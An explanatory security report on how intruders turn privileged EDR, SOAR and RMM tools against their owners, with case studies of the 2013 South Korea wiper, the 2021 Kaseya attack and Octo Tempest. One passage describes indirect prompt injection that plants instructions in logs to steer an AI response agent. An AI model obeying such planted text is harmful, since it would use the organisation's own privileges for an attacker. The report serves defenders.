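# Highly Privileged Security Automation as a Target for Attackers

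## What security automation may do, and how attackers can turn it

Security automation is software that watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and lets staff or another program act on those computers remotely. Most of its users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that looks for attacks and responds to them. The software needs rights to run commands on other machines, cut them off from the network, change their settings and sometimes erase them. Anyone who gains control of the software also gains those rights. In March 2026, intruders at the medical technology company Stryker reportedly reset its devices with the remote wipe function of Microsoft Intune, the service Stryker used to manage them, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

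IT departments use related tools for routine maintenance. These have much the same privileges as security automation, so the difference hardly matters to an intruder.

### The tools

A security information and event management system (SIEM) mostly reads data, collecting the logs that computers and network devices produce and raising an alert when something in them looks wrong. A security orchestration, automation and response platform (SOAR) acts on the alerts by running playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that start when an alert meets set conditions. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as typical steps.

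A SOAR platform usually carries out such steps by sending commands to other security products, so it needs credentials for each of them. For instance, to connect Palo Alto Networks' SOAR product to the company's endpoint product, an administrator generates an API key (in effect a long password for software) and assigns it a role. One available role, "Privileged Responder", gives the key the broadest power to execute commands but withholds some other permissions.

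Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts an agent, a small program that runs all the time, on each laptop and server. The agent records activity and runs instructions sent from a central console. Some instructions are single actions, such as isolating the machine. Live response gives the console operator a remote command line on the machine and lets them transfer files to and from it.

Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software lets IT staff and outside contractors run many computers from one place. It too can include a remote command line. NinjaOne's RMM product gives system administrators this function by default, and they can grant it to other technicians. Endpoint management services such as Intune configure and update an organisation's enrolled devices, and can also erase them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) lists device wiping among the high-impact actions of such a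 service, along with changes to applications, scripts and administrators' roles.

In practice the categories overlap. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *Elevated Administrative Access Using BeyondTrust Jump Client on Autopilot-Deployed Windows Devices* describes a remote-support program that the university installs through Intune. Because Intune installs it with the rights of the operating system, support staff can open a command line with those rights. Someone who controlled the university's Intune could presumably install other programs the same way.

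### Which account does the work

Every remote action involves two accounts. The operator signs in to the console with a personal account, which may have no special privileges anywhere else. The agent on the target machine then carries out the action under its own local account, which is normally the most privileged account on that machine.

According to VMware's manual for Carbon Black EDR, all live-response commands run as SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its own services, which can do practically anything on the machine. The commands can start any program, end a process, edit the registry (the database of Windows settings), delete a file without sending it to the Recycle Bin, and copy the machine's entire memory, which often contains the credentials of signed-in users. In the cloud version, commands run as SYSTEM on Windows and as root, its equivalent, on Mac and Linux, according to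 Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Audit and Remediation (Audit and Remediation)*.

So the real limit is the console's rules about who may open a session, and these differ between makers. Microsoft's *Investigate entities on devices using live response* sets out the rules for Defender, its EDR product. The other makers' rules are in CrowdStrike's *RTR Scripts*, Sophos' *Set up and start Live Response* and Palo Alto Networks' *Live Terminal permissions*.

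| Product | Who may open a session | What a session allows |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black EDR (VMware) | Global administrators, and members of a team with the Analyst role for that machine | Running programs, changing and deleting files, editing the registry, copying memory |
| Defender (Microsoft) | Holders of a basic or an advanced live-response permission | Basic: looking around and downloading files. Advanced: also running scripts, placing files, isolating some machines |
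| Falcon (CrowdStrike) | Holders of one of three permission levels | Reading only; or changing files, processes and the registry; or, at the top level, running custom scripts |
| Sophos EDR (Sophos) | "Super Admins", and custom roles with the permission to start sessions | Stopping processes, browsing and deleting files, restarting the device |
| Cortex XSIAM (Palo Alto Networks) | Suggested: second- and third-line analysts, threat hunters, security engineers | A full command line, file transfer and deletion, ending processes |

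Palo Alto Networks advises against giving the function to first-line analysts, who sort incoming alerts, because they might accidentally damage a machine or spoil evidence. Limiting the function to senior analysts doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over an analyst's account, since a senior analyst's account is more useful to steal.

Software, like people, can hold these permissions. CrowdStrike lets a SOAR workflow run response scripts when a security event triggers it. Such arrangements depend on service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person and usually have lasting rights and a stored key or password. Evans explains in *How Poorly Secured Service Accounts Lead to Breaches* that intruders like these accounts because administrators often give them more rights than the job needs and then watch them less closely than employees' accounts. Administrators grant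 the extra rights to get the setup finished and avoid interruptions.

### From an analyst's account to the whole domain

The power these permissions can give is clearest on domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. Many organisations keep their user accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of people, computers and groups. Domain controllers check sign-ins and store a protected form of every password, so anyone who controls one controls every account. Security staff call systems that give this much control Tier 0.

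Now take an organisation with an ordinary EDR installation.

1. The security team installs the EDR agent on the domain controllers, as it does on all other servers.
2. An analyst's console account has a role that permits live response on servers, scripts included.
3. Someone signed in to that account opens a session on a domain controller and runs a script, which the agent executes as SYSTEM.
4. On a domain controller, SYSTEM may create a new user and add it to Domain Admins, the group that administers the whole domain.

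*Abuse and Detection of M365D Live Response for privilege escalation*, a walkthrough with logs from March 2023, shows how someone with an analyst's login to Microsoft's product can gain the power to reset anyone's password. In a test environment, the tester used the product's console to create a new administrator and to download a copy of the directory's database, which holds the stored passwords. Microsoft lists the download command among the basic ones, so even the weaker permission, which allows only basic commands, may be dangerous on a domain controller. Windows recorded Local System as the account that created the administrator, so an investigator would need the EDR product's own records to identify the person responsible.

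*What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023) argues that the analyst's account is Tier 0, even though it belongs to no administrators' group and would not appear in a review of Domain Admins. The argument rests on the clean source principle, which holds that whatever a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. If the analyst controls the EDR and the EDR controls the domain controller, the analyst controls the domain controller. The paper therefore defines Tier 0 as the assets that control an organisation's identities, together with everything on which the security of those assets depends. Microsoft's list of privileged roles, which the paper reproduces, includes the administrators of any management or security tool that has agents on such systems.

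SpecterOps, a security company, extends the argument from EDR to SCCM, a Microsoft product for managing computers. It says SCCM is a Tier 0 system if it manages the domain controllers. *Limiting Domain Controller Attack Surface* (Blake, 2025) also applies the argument to the people who maintain the server on which the tool runs. Blake, who assesses Active Directory installations for a living, reports that organisations are often reluctant to admit that their patch-management team is effectively Tier 0.

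Microsoft's version has several controls that can limit this path. Live response for servers is a separate setting, which Microsoft recommends turning on. An operator can run only scripts that are already in a shared library, and adding to the library requires a further permission. Unsigned PowerShell scripts, the kind an intruder would most likely bring, run only if an administrator has allowed them. An organisation can also sort its machines into device groups and give only a few people access to the group with the domain controllers. With all of these controls in place, an ordinary analyst's account falls short of Tier 0. But the organisation must have set up the device-group restriction, and the same walkthrough recommends treating every account without one as Tier 0, including the accounts of applications that hold live-response permissions.

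### Why the rights are so broad, and misuse so hard to see

Security tools have this much access partly because their work requires it. An intruder chooses which machine to attack and when, so the defenders' tool has to be able to reach every machine at any hour. Malicious software often runs with SYSTEM rights, and a tool with lesser rights could not remove it. The Australian Signals Directorate credits SOAR platforms with matching the pace of attackers who automate their own work. A platform could not do this if it had to wait for someone to grant it access.

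Vendors' default settings can give these tools broad reach. Once a Sophos customer turns on live response, it can connect to all computers, and a separate setting does the same for all servers. When an analyst isolates a machine through Defender, Microsoft keeps the machine connected to the Defender service so that the investigation can continue. This is sensible, but it also means that isolation does not stop an intruder who is using the Defender console.

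Blake advises limiting the software on domain controllers to what is strictly required and putting each addition through its own approval process. This is less drastic than taking the agent off the most sensitive servers, which would close the attack path but leave those servers unmonitored, a result few security teams would accept.

Misuse is hard to spot because it looks much like normal use. The program is signed by a known vendor, and its traffic goes to the usual address. Administrators sometimes exclude the tool's folders from antivirus scanning so that the two products do not interfere with each other, which leaves any file placed there unscanned. A SIEM looks for unusual activity, but opening a command line on someone else's computer is routine in a SOC. The Australian Signals Directorate says the broader practice of attacking with an organisation's own legitimate tools, known as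 living off the land, is difficult to identify and prevent. Detection rules may also exempt some activity by the EDR's own components. HEAL Security reports that researchers at InfoGuard Labs found commands could evade Palo Alto Networks' detection rules when they came through its remote-shell component, which the product treats as trusted.

An intruder with enough rights can change what defenders see. According to Microsoft's table of permissions, the Defender permission to take response actions also covers the lists of what automation blocks and allows, and a separate permission covers alert tuning. Microsoft also warns that attackers with privileged access can disable the controls meant to catch them.

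Sophos logs who opened each session, on which device, for what stated purpose and with which commands, and Microsoft keeps a comparable command log. The difficulty is getting someone to read these logs in time. An organisation might copy Defender's records into its SIEM through the API that lists actions taken on machines. But that list omits live-response sessions that an operator opens by hand from the device's page in the console, and an intruder with a stolen login would probably start there.

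### Three ways to turn a tool against its owner

An attacker can use these rights by taking over an operator's account or key, exploiting a flaw in the tool's server, or supplying input that makes the tool act wrongly, and each method requires different defences.

Taking over an account is the most direct way to turn security automation against its owner. A password alone may not be enough if the console also asks for a second proof of identity, but attackers can get around this. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack that secretly relays the victim's sign-in to Microsoft 365 and steals the session token, which keeps a user logged in. Until the token expires, the attacker needs neither the password nor the second proof. A program's stored key is even easier to use, because no person is there to answer a prompt. According to Evans, the security company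 ReliaQuest found compromised service accounts in 85% of a sample of breaches it handled between January and July 2024, up from 71% a year earlier. Those figures cover all service accounts, not only those of security tools.

A stolen account's value to an attacker depends on which permissions its role combines. Palo Alto Networks' *Privileged Security Admin* (2024) describes a ready-made role that combines remote command-line access, script execution and playbook editing. Someone who can edit a playbook can make the platform run the new steps later, using the platform's own key.

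An attacker who exploits the server doesn't need an operator's account. The agents carry out what the server sends them, so a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server exposes every machine with an agent. Strong sign-in rules for operators don't help if the flaw can be exploited without signing in. Under the clean source principle, the server must be protected as well as the most sensitive machine it manages, but a management server with a page open to the internet often has much weaker protection.

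The remaining way is to trick a program into using its own rights for the attacker, who never holds those rights. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer was allowed to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user who wasn't allowed to write there named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

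Attackers can also misuse a playbook. If one disables any account after repeated failed sign-ins from abroad, an outsider can lock out the finance director at a chosen time with only the director's user name and a computer in another country. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate the systems involved. An attacker would be causing the same kind of error deliberately. The platform can only perform the steps written into the playbook, which limits the damage.

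That limit is much higher when a response agent replaces the playbook. A response agent is an AI agent, built on a language model, that investigates alerts and can carry out response actions. It follows no fixed sequence of steps. According to the security company Netwrix, such an agent's next move often depends on what it has just read, and if a document or web page contains wording that the model interprets as an instruction, the model can act on it. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read so that the system follows them. The weakness exists because language models receive the operator's instructions and the material under investigation as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two.

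Much of what an agent reads in a security operations center (SOC) comes from outsiders. The logs include user names from failed sign-ins, subject lines of suspicious emails and browsers' user-agent strings, and an attacker can write any of these. If the agent follows instructions planted in that text, it becomes a confused deputy, and the attacker could use it to do anything its account permits.

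### When the intruder brings the tool

An intruder can also install a new tool, usually a legitimate RMM product, and connect it to their own account rather than take over a tool the victim already uses. Markovic reports that the security company Huntress found attackers using legitimate RMM software in 45% of the endpoint incidents it recorded in the first quarter of 2026. In one of its cases, a fake service agreement installed a product called Tiflux, and the intruder then added three more remote-access programs to the same device. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) describes a similar pattern seen by Microsoft's researchers, in which phishing emails led to one RMM product and the attackers used it to install a second, so that they had another way in if the defenders found the first.

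A newly installed RMM program at first gives an intruder access only to the machine on which somebody clicked, whereas a stolen EDR console reaches every machine with an agent. But the intruder needs neither a stolen administrator login nor a server flaw, and gets lasting access through a legitimate program that antivirus software is unlikely to remove. The Huntress researchers suggest asking the security team which RMM tools it has approved and what would alert it to any other. If the intruder uses an approved product, a list of approved names won't reveal it, so defenders have to check whose account each copy reports to.

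## Management servers that pushed malware: South Korea 2013 and Kaseya 2021

In March 2013, attackers took over software update servers and used them to wipe computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. In July 2021, a ransomware gang used Kaseya VSA, an RMM product, to lock the files of as many as 1,500 businesses, most of them customers of Kaseya's customers.

### South Korea, 20 March 2013

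At about two in the afternoon, computers at three South Korean broadcasters (KBS, MBC and YTN) and three banks (Shinhan, Nonghyup and Jeju) went down and would not restart. IIJ's *Infrastructure Security*, a quarterly review by a Japanese internet provider, reports that the six organisations lost tens of thousands of computers and that some cash machines stopped working. The broadcasters stayed on the air, according to Dark Reading's *South Korea Changes Story On Bank Hacks*.

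The cause was a wiper, a program that destroys data with no ransom demand. IIJ's analysts obtained samples and reported that the wiper overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts, then the contents of the drives, and restarted Windows five minutes later. Some versions began at once, but others were set to start at two or three o'clock on 20 March, so the attackers could install them beforehand and make machines at several organisations fail together.

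The wiper shut down two programs, AhnLab Policy Agent and Hauri ViRobot ISMS, before it destroyed anything. AhnLab and Hauri are South Korean security companies. The six organisations used management products from companies like these to send updates to their computers. The day after the attack, South Korea's communications regulator announced that the malware had come from the management servers. The attackers had used the servers to distribute the wiper as if it were an ordinary update.

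According to IIJ's reconstruction, the attackers first infected some PCs inside each organisation, then broke into the management server and sent the wiper from there. Nobody had confirmed how the first PCs became infected, though several security companies suspected an email attachment or a malicious website.

AhnLab gave two accounts of the second stage. It first said that the attackers had used stolen user names and passwords to get into the patch management systems and had exploited no security hole in any AhnLab product, as Vigilance's *Hackers mindless as ever embark on ferocious war against targeted banks* reported. The company also stressed that the victims ran these systems themselves, according to Computertrends' *South Korean cyberattacks used hijacked patch management accounts*. On 29 March, however, AhnLab published interim results of its own inquiry into the Nonghyup case, which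 found that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the version of its management server in use there that let someone skip the login.

So the first statement was wrong about at least one victim. The correction covered only Nonghyup, so stolen logins remain the best available explanation for the other AhnLab customers. Neither statement covers organisations that used Hauri's product, and IIJ mentions reports that the malware reached some victims through a different system. Stricter login rules would have helped only against the use of stolen passwords.

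The usual figure for the damage is 32,000 machines, which Vigilance calls servers and Computertrends calls PCs. PCs seem far more likely, as six organisations would hardly have had an average of about 5,300 servers each. AhnLab didn't know how many of the machines had received the wiper through its software.

Some of the damage went beyond the PCs that the management servers managed, because the malware could spread from an administrator's PC to Unix servers that had no AhnLab or Hauri agent. It searched each PC for the settings files of two programs that administrators use to log in to Unix servers. If it found a saved server name and administrator's password, it copied a Unix version of the wiper to that server and ran it.

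South Korea's financial regulator, FSC (2013), reported that the banks were working again by 11 a.m. the next day, except for some Nonghyup branches. The joint response team announced on 29 March that it had finished restoring the affected systems. Officials initially said that someone had used a Chinese internet address to reach Nonghyup's update server, but they later withdrew the claim. On 10 April, the government blamed North Korea, as Rappler reported.

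The South Korean attack did not take especially advanced malware. *Analysis of the 2013.3.20 South Korea APT Attack* (2013) found that various components were not new and that earlier attacks on the country had used more advanced techniques. US-CERT's warning, *South Korean Malware Attack* (2013), describes the design as "low sophistication – high damage". US-CERT rated the malware a low risk to American infrastructure because the attackers had written it for South Korean targets, but expected the underlying ideas to work in many ordinary company networks. It also warned, eight years before the Kaseya attack, that intruders could take over patch management and remote helpdesk systems and use them to subvert every other security control.

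### The false update from Kaseya VSA

Many smaller businesses have no IT department and hire a managed service provider, a contractor that looks after the computers of many clients. Kaseya sells VSA to these providers. A provider installs the VSA agent on its clients' computers and controls them all from a VSA server, which it runs itself or rents from Kaseya as a cloud service.

On Friday 2 July 2021, just before US Independence Day, the Russian-speaking ransomware gang REvil attacked the Kaseya servers that providers ran themselves. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Users of Kaseya's cloud version were not affected, according to the *Client Advisory* (2021) from the cyber insurer CFC.

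The attack went as follows.

1. REvil exploited previously unfixed flaws in the VSA server. These let the gang get past the login and run commands on the server, so it didn't need any provider's password.
2. The gang had the server issue what looked like a repair to the agent, named "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont identified this false update, as The Cyber Post reported. The server sent the malicious script to all the machines it managed, according to Zscaler's *Kaseya Supply Chain Ransomware Attack*.
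3. On each machine, an encoded file arrived in the agent's working folder, where the agent keeps the files it needs for its tasks. Its name suggested a security certificate.
4. The script decoded the file into a program with a renamed copy of a tool that comes with Windows, then deleted the encoded file and the copied tool.
5. The Kaseya agent started the program. Because the agent ran with system-level rights, the program did too, and it began to install the ransomware.

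Sophos' *Independence Day* describes the last three steps. The program had a valid digital signature, which Windows normally uses to identify a program's maker. The signing certificate belonged to a company called PB03 Transport Ltd., and Sophos had seen it only on REvil's malware. Sophos suspected that the gang had stolen the certificate or obtained it by fraud. Checking that the signature was Kaseya's, not just that it was valid, would have stopped the program.

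The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group of volunteer researchers, had already found the most serious of the flaws, CVE-2021-30116, while studying administration tools and had told Kaseya. The institute and Kaseya were still working towards a coordinated announcement when REvil struck, according to Trend Micro's *IT Management Platform Kaseya Hit With Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware*. Installing every available update therefore did not protect a provider. Keeping the server's login page off the open internet could have protected it, but many providers wanted to reach the server from anywhere.

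### The folder that antivirus ignored

In its setup instructions, Kaseya asked customers to exempt the agent's working folder from antivirus scanning. Without the exemption, an antivirus program might misidentify a script as malware and delete it partway through a routine repair, on hundreds of machines at once.

Because of the exemption, the antivirus program would not inspect the encoded file when it arrived, or the ransomware installer when the script unpacked it. REvil could plan to use the exempt folder without studying each of the 1,500 businesses, because the folder was in the same place on most machines and the vendor's public instructions described the exemption.

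It is hard to tell how much the exemption helped REvil. Some antivirus products only skip scanning the files in an exempted folder, while others also ignore what those files do when they run. The first kind might still have detected one program rewriting thousands of documents. REvil evidently did not rely on the exemption alone. Its script also tried to turn off several Microsoft Defender protections, and its installer loaded the ransomware with an old but genuine copy of a Defender program. The South Korean wiper had also shut down security software.

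An organisation can narrow such exemptions, for example by exempting only particular files that the vendor has signed and still scanning the rest of the folder. Removing the exemptions entirely would stop some management tools from working properly.

### From 60 customers to 1,500 businesses

The providers ran the vulnerable servers, but the machines REvil encrypted mostly belonged to their clients. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, had to close its 800 stores for almost a week, according to Wikipedia's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack*. Some were in villages with no other food shop. Visma, a Norwegian software company, managed some of Coop's systems and was among the first companies named in news reports. Coop's own passwords and update habits made little difference, because the instruction to install the ransomware came from a server that controlled Coop's computers.

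Kaseya's figures changed during the investigation. On 6 July the company said the attack had affected about 60 direct customers and about 1,500 businesses downstream, according to Cisco Talos (2021). Wikipedia cites a news report from that day that gave a range of 800 to 1,500. Zscaler used an earlier count.

| Count | Direct customers | Businesses downstream | Businesses per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
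| Kaseya on 6 July, as reported by Cisco Talos | About 60 | About 1,500 | 25 |
| The same, with the lower end of the range cited by Wikipedia | About 60 | 800 | 13 |
| Early count in Zscaler | Fewer than 40 | More than 1,000 | More than 25 |

If each direct customer ran one server, each server REvil broke into gave it access to an average of 13 to 25 businesses, or a few more on the early count. The gang used the same method about 60 times. Reaching 1,500 businesses one by one would have taken 25 times as many break-ins, against networks with different weaknesses. In South Korea, a captured server reached only the machines of the organisation that owned it, so the attackers had to break into each victim separately.

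REvil claimed to have encrypted more than a million machines. Spread across 1,500 businesses, that would average roughly 670 each. This seems high for the small firms that usually hire a service provider, although a few clients as large as Coop would raise the average. A gang negotiating a ransom also has a reason to exaggerate.

Recovery is also slower when many clients depend on one provider. A small business whose computers fail normally calls its service provider. In July 2021, a typical affected provider had about 25 clients in this position at once, and it could not use its VSA server to help them.

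### The ransom and the recovery

On 5 July, REvil offered to release a universal decryptor, a single key that would unlock every victim's files, for $70 million in bitcoin. That is about $47,000 for each of 1,500 businesses, but someone would have had to organise the payment. CFC saw no signs that the gang had also copied data, so victims with sound backups had less reason to pay than in attacks where criminals threaten to publish stolen data.

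Kaseya had shut down its cloud service as a precaution and issued a security advisory to customers who ran their own servers. On 4 July it released a tool that checked servers and managed machines for signs of the attack. Cisco Talos cautioned that an organisation using VSA might have been compromised even if no ransomware had appeared. Kaseya released the fix on 11 July, so some providers went without their main tool for nine days. Coop did not pay the ransom, but waited for Kaseya's update and rebuilt its systems from scratch.

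On 22 July Kaseya announced that it had obtained a universal decryption key and would help victims use it. The key was of little use to businesses that had already paid the ransom or rebuilt their systems.

Accounts differ on how the key got out. In *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)*, Blechová quotes a post that REvil made on a Russian-language forum on 9 September. According to the gang, one of its programmers had misclicked and sent out the universal key with a batch of keys meant for one victim. Later that month, the American press reported that the FBI had obtained the key by getting into the gang's servers and had withheld it for almost three weeks while it prepared an operation against REvil. The gang's version is less reliable, because criminals who depend on paying customers would rather admit to a mistake than to a breach of their own systems.

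In November 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that police had arrested a Ukrainian man over the attack.

### The same route since 2021

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls this technique Software Deployment Tools (T1072). It covers intruders who gain access to an organisation's central management software and use it to run commands or move through the network. *Software Deployment Tools* (MITRE, 2017, last revised May 2026) includes the South Korean wiper among its examples. Another example is the hacking group APT32, which took over McAfee ePO, the server that manages McAfee's security products, and distributed malware as an ordinary deployment task. The ransomware group Medusa has used the commercial deployment products BigFix and PDQ Deploy to spread its encryption program.

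South Korean companies have continued to face this kind of attack. AhnLab later found that Andariel, a group with ties to the Lazarus hackers, was distributing malware through an asset management program. The group had exploited a central management product in an earlier case.

The attacks on SimpleHelp, another RMM product, are closer to the Kaseya attack. CISA's *Ransomware Actors Exploit Unpatched SimpleHelp Remote Monitoring and Management* (2025) warns that ransomware gangs had been exploiting unpatched copies since January 2025. In one case they reached the customers of a company that makes billing software for utilities. They likely got in through CVE-2024-57727, a path traversal flaw that lets an outsider request files the server should not expose. Versions 5.5.7 and earlier have this flaw and several others.

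In May 2025 Sophos had warned of a similar case, in which a gang using the DragonForce ransomware exploited a vulnerable SimpleHelp server to attack a managed service provider and its customers (SecurityWeek, 2025). CISA describes the attacks on the utility company's customers as double extortion, in which the criminals encrypt the data and also threaten to publish a stolen copy. Good backups protect a victim only against the encryption. CISA did not say how many victims there were, so a multiplier like Kaseya's can't be calculated, and it declined to tell The Record which attacks had prompted the warning (*CISA warns of SimpleHelp ransomware compromises*, 2025).

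SimpleHelp's customers could have installed a fix, unlike Kaseya's in 2021. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 13 February 2025, four months before it issued the advisory. Some organisations may not have realised the warning applied to them, because other software companies build SimpleHelp into their own products. CISA therefore advises customers to look for SimpleHelp's remote access service on their computers and check its settings file to see which server it connects to. If that server belongs to a supplier, the supplier has to install the update.

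## Intruders at the victim's own EDR console: Octo Tempest, 2023 to 2025

Unlike REvil, which exploited flaws in Kaseya's server and needed no password, the criminals whom Microsoft calls Octo Tempest usually sign in, often after persuading a help desk to give them someone else's account. In one intrusion, probably in the second half of 2023, they signed in to the victim's EDR console and changed a setting so that a known ransomware file could run. They then used the victim's own device management system to send the file to the victim's computers.

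### The group

Octo Tempest is better known in the press as Scattered Spider. Other security companies call it 0ktapus, UNC3944 or Muddled Libra. In an October 2023 report, Microsoft described the group's members as native English speakers who first appeared in early 2022. They began with SIM swaps, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move someone's number to a new SIM card and then receives that person's login codes. The group sold swaps to other criminals and used them to steal cryptocurrency from wealthy people.

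By early 2023 the group was stealing companies' data and extorting them, sometimes with physical threats. In mid-2023 it became an affiliate of BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, a gang that supplied ransomware to other criminals. Microsoft found the partnership notable because Eastern European ransomware gangs had previously refused to do business with English-speaking criminals.

The various names don't cover exactly the same people. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and incident response team, considers Muddled Libra one part of a loose collective whose members met on Discord and Telegram. In May 2025, Unit 42 reported that police had arrested several key members over the previous year and that others had quickly replaced them. A method that one security company has seen may therefore be the habit of only a few members.

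The group's main technique is to phone a help desk and pretend to be an employee, and fluent English helps with this. Unit 42 has seen callers get both a password and a second sign-in factor reset in one call. They keep the call going until the worker gives in and skips a check.

### From the help desk to the EDR

Microsoft's *Octo Tempest Ransomware & Extortion*, the fourth in a series of short case reports, describes the intrusion in which the group used the EDR console. The customer had received a stream of fraudulent emails and text messages and suspected that one had worked.

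The group already had personal details about a highly privileged employee, probably from an earlier break-in. A caller used these details to gain the help desk's trust, then persuaded staff to remove the device that confirmed the employee's logins and reset the password. The company required a second factor at sign-in, so the intruders registered their own, which let them pass the check from then on.

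Next, they made sure they could return if the company took this account back. Many organisations use federation, in which a separate server called an identity provider confirms who a user is and other systems accept its signed statements. The intruders altered the company's federation settings so that they could sign in as any employee without that employee's password. According to Microsoft's October 2023 account, the group's forged statements also certify that the user has passed the second-factor check. Changing everyone's password would not have ended this access. The company had to find and remove the altered setting.

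The intruders then searched the company's email and SharePoint document library for information about IT procedures and the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the internal network from outside. They found the instructions and connected with the password and second factor they had obtained at the start.

Once on the internal network, the intruders found credentials for the EDR and signed in to its console. Microsoft does not say where the credentials were or whether the console required a second factor.

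### One entry on the allow list

EDR products recognise many malicious files by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and two different files practically never have the same one. The EDR agent blocks a file if its hash matches that of known malware. It sometimes blocks harmless software by mistake, so administrators can add a file's hash to an allow list to let the file run.

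The intruders used the console to allow the hash of a known ransomware file. Any change to a file changes its hash, so the exception would cover only that exact file, but that was all they needed. Allowing the file was also less conspicuous than removing the EDR, because the agents would keep running and reporting as usual. A manager checking that every computer had an agent would have found nothing wrong.

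The EDR raised alerts, but the customer didn't resolve them. Microsoft blames a "lack of operational visibility over the EDR platform", which presumably means that nobody was watching the console closely enough. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the alerts concerned the changed setting, the ransomware or some earlier step. An alert about the setting would have given the customer a chance to undo the change before the ransomware went out, while an alert about the ransomware might have come too late.

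Finally, the intruders used the company's device management system to send the ransomware to all systems. They would otherwise have needed another way to get the file onto every machine, and the EDR agents would have recognised and blocked it if the intruders had not already made the change in the EDR.

Microsoft wrote in its summary of the attack that the BlackCat ransomware encrypted the systems that lacked adequate EDR or antivirus protection, and that devices running Microsoft Defender blocked it. If so, the exception did not apply to Defender on those devices, and the console probably belonged to another company's product. A second security product with separate settings would then have protected some machines after the intruders changed the settings of the first. But Microsoft had a reason to mention this result, because it sells Defender and installed it widely on the customer's systems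 as part of its response.

Microsoft doesn't name the victim or the EDR product, and it doesn't say how many machines were encrypted or when the attack happened. However, the group began using BlackCat in June 2023, and Unit 42 reports that the group's new attacks shifted to data theft after the US Justice Department disrupted BlackCat's operations that December.

### What malware could not have done

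An intruder who relies on ordinary malware has to get it onto each machine, obtain enough rights to run it there and keep the EDR from stopping it. Unit 42 found that the group preferred to move around a network with Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling another computer remotely. Remote Desktop requires a separate connection and a working login for each machine. An EDR console is already connected to every machine that has an agent, and it lists them all, so an intruder doesn't have to search the network for them and risk setting off an alarm.

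Commands sent through live response also run with the machine's highest privileges, inside a program the company trusts. According to Microsoft's summary, Octo Tempest used the management tools' built-in remote command lines to install its own tools on devices across the victim's network.

Malware can attack security software too, as REvil's script did by trying to turn off Microsoft Defender's protections on each machine. Many products now have tamper protection, which prevents programs on a computer from stopping the security software or changing its settings. Tamper protection is much less useful against an intruder in the console, because the security team also changes settings from there and the agent has to accept them.

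The console also controls what defenders see. Unit 42 observed the group clearing alerts in EDR consoles. An analyst starting a later shift might well assume that a colleague had investigated and closed the alerts. Malware on a single laptop could perhaps stop that laptop from reporting, but it couldn't clear the records of all the others.

### Security staff as targets

The intrusion was part of a wider pattern. Microsoft reported in October 2023 that the group takes over the accounts of security staff in particular. Through these accounts, the group has used EDR and device management products to allow malicious tools, weaken or remove security software, and deliver malware. It has also used these products to copy files from employees' computers, including Signal message databases and files containing passwords.

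The group also used them to install RMM software, which gave it a way back in if the security team closed the stolen account. Unit 42 often found half a dozen or more RMM products at a single victim.

The group can reach a console in more than one way. *Cybercriminal Gang UNC3944 Runs VMs Inside Victims' Infrastructure via vSphere and Azure* (Apostol, 2024) summarises findings from the security company Mandiant, which saw the group use stolen logins to open victims' applications. These included products from the EDR maker CrowdStrike and from CyberArk, which makes software for guarding administrators' passwords. Many companies use single sign-on, under which one login opens all of an employee's applications. If the EDR console is among them, an intruder who gets that login through the help desk, or who forges a federation, can open the console too. A company can avoid this by giving the console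 a separate login, but that password has to be stored somewhere, and in the case above the intruders found the credentials.

Unit 42's *Global business defends against multiphased Muddled Libra cyberattack* describes five attacks within one week on an outsourcing company. The intruders used the victim's own security tools to move through its network. The page advertises Unit 42's services and doesn't explain which tools the intruders used or how they used them.

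Microsoft and Unit 42 both report that the group used EDR consoles against the victims that owned them. Both companies sell EDR products and recommend them in these publications, but they compete with each other and employ separate investigators, so their reports are good evidence that this happened more than once. The reports don't show how often, because neither company counts the victims whose consoles the group entered. They also rarely name victims, so some of their cases may be the same.

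### Deleting the vendors' warnings

A security vendor may email its customer when someone changes an important setting, which can alert staff who are not looking at the console. Octo Tempest countered this by changing the rules in security staff's mailboxes to automatically delete vendor emails that might raise suspicion.

Unit 42 also saw rules that forwarded messages from certain security vendors to the intruders, which let them follow the investigation as well as interfere with it. In cases from 2025, CrowdStrike found that the group had created transport rules, which an administrator sets on the mail system itself, to delete or redirect warnings about suspicious account activity. One rule sent a user's mail to an outside address that the group probably controlled.

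The intruders also listened in on the response. Microsoft reports that they joined, recorded and transcribed victims' calls, and sent taunts and threats over Slack, Zoom and Teams. If a security team discusses its plans on the company's usual systems, the intruders may learn which account it will close next. Microsoft therefore advises using a separate means of communication.

The group sometimes evaded detection without using a security product. Unit 42 found that it re-enabled old Active Directory accounts to avoid common SIEM rules. A rule that looks for newly created accounts, for instance, would not flag an account that had existed for years.

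### What the group did in 2025

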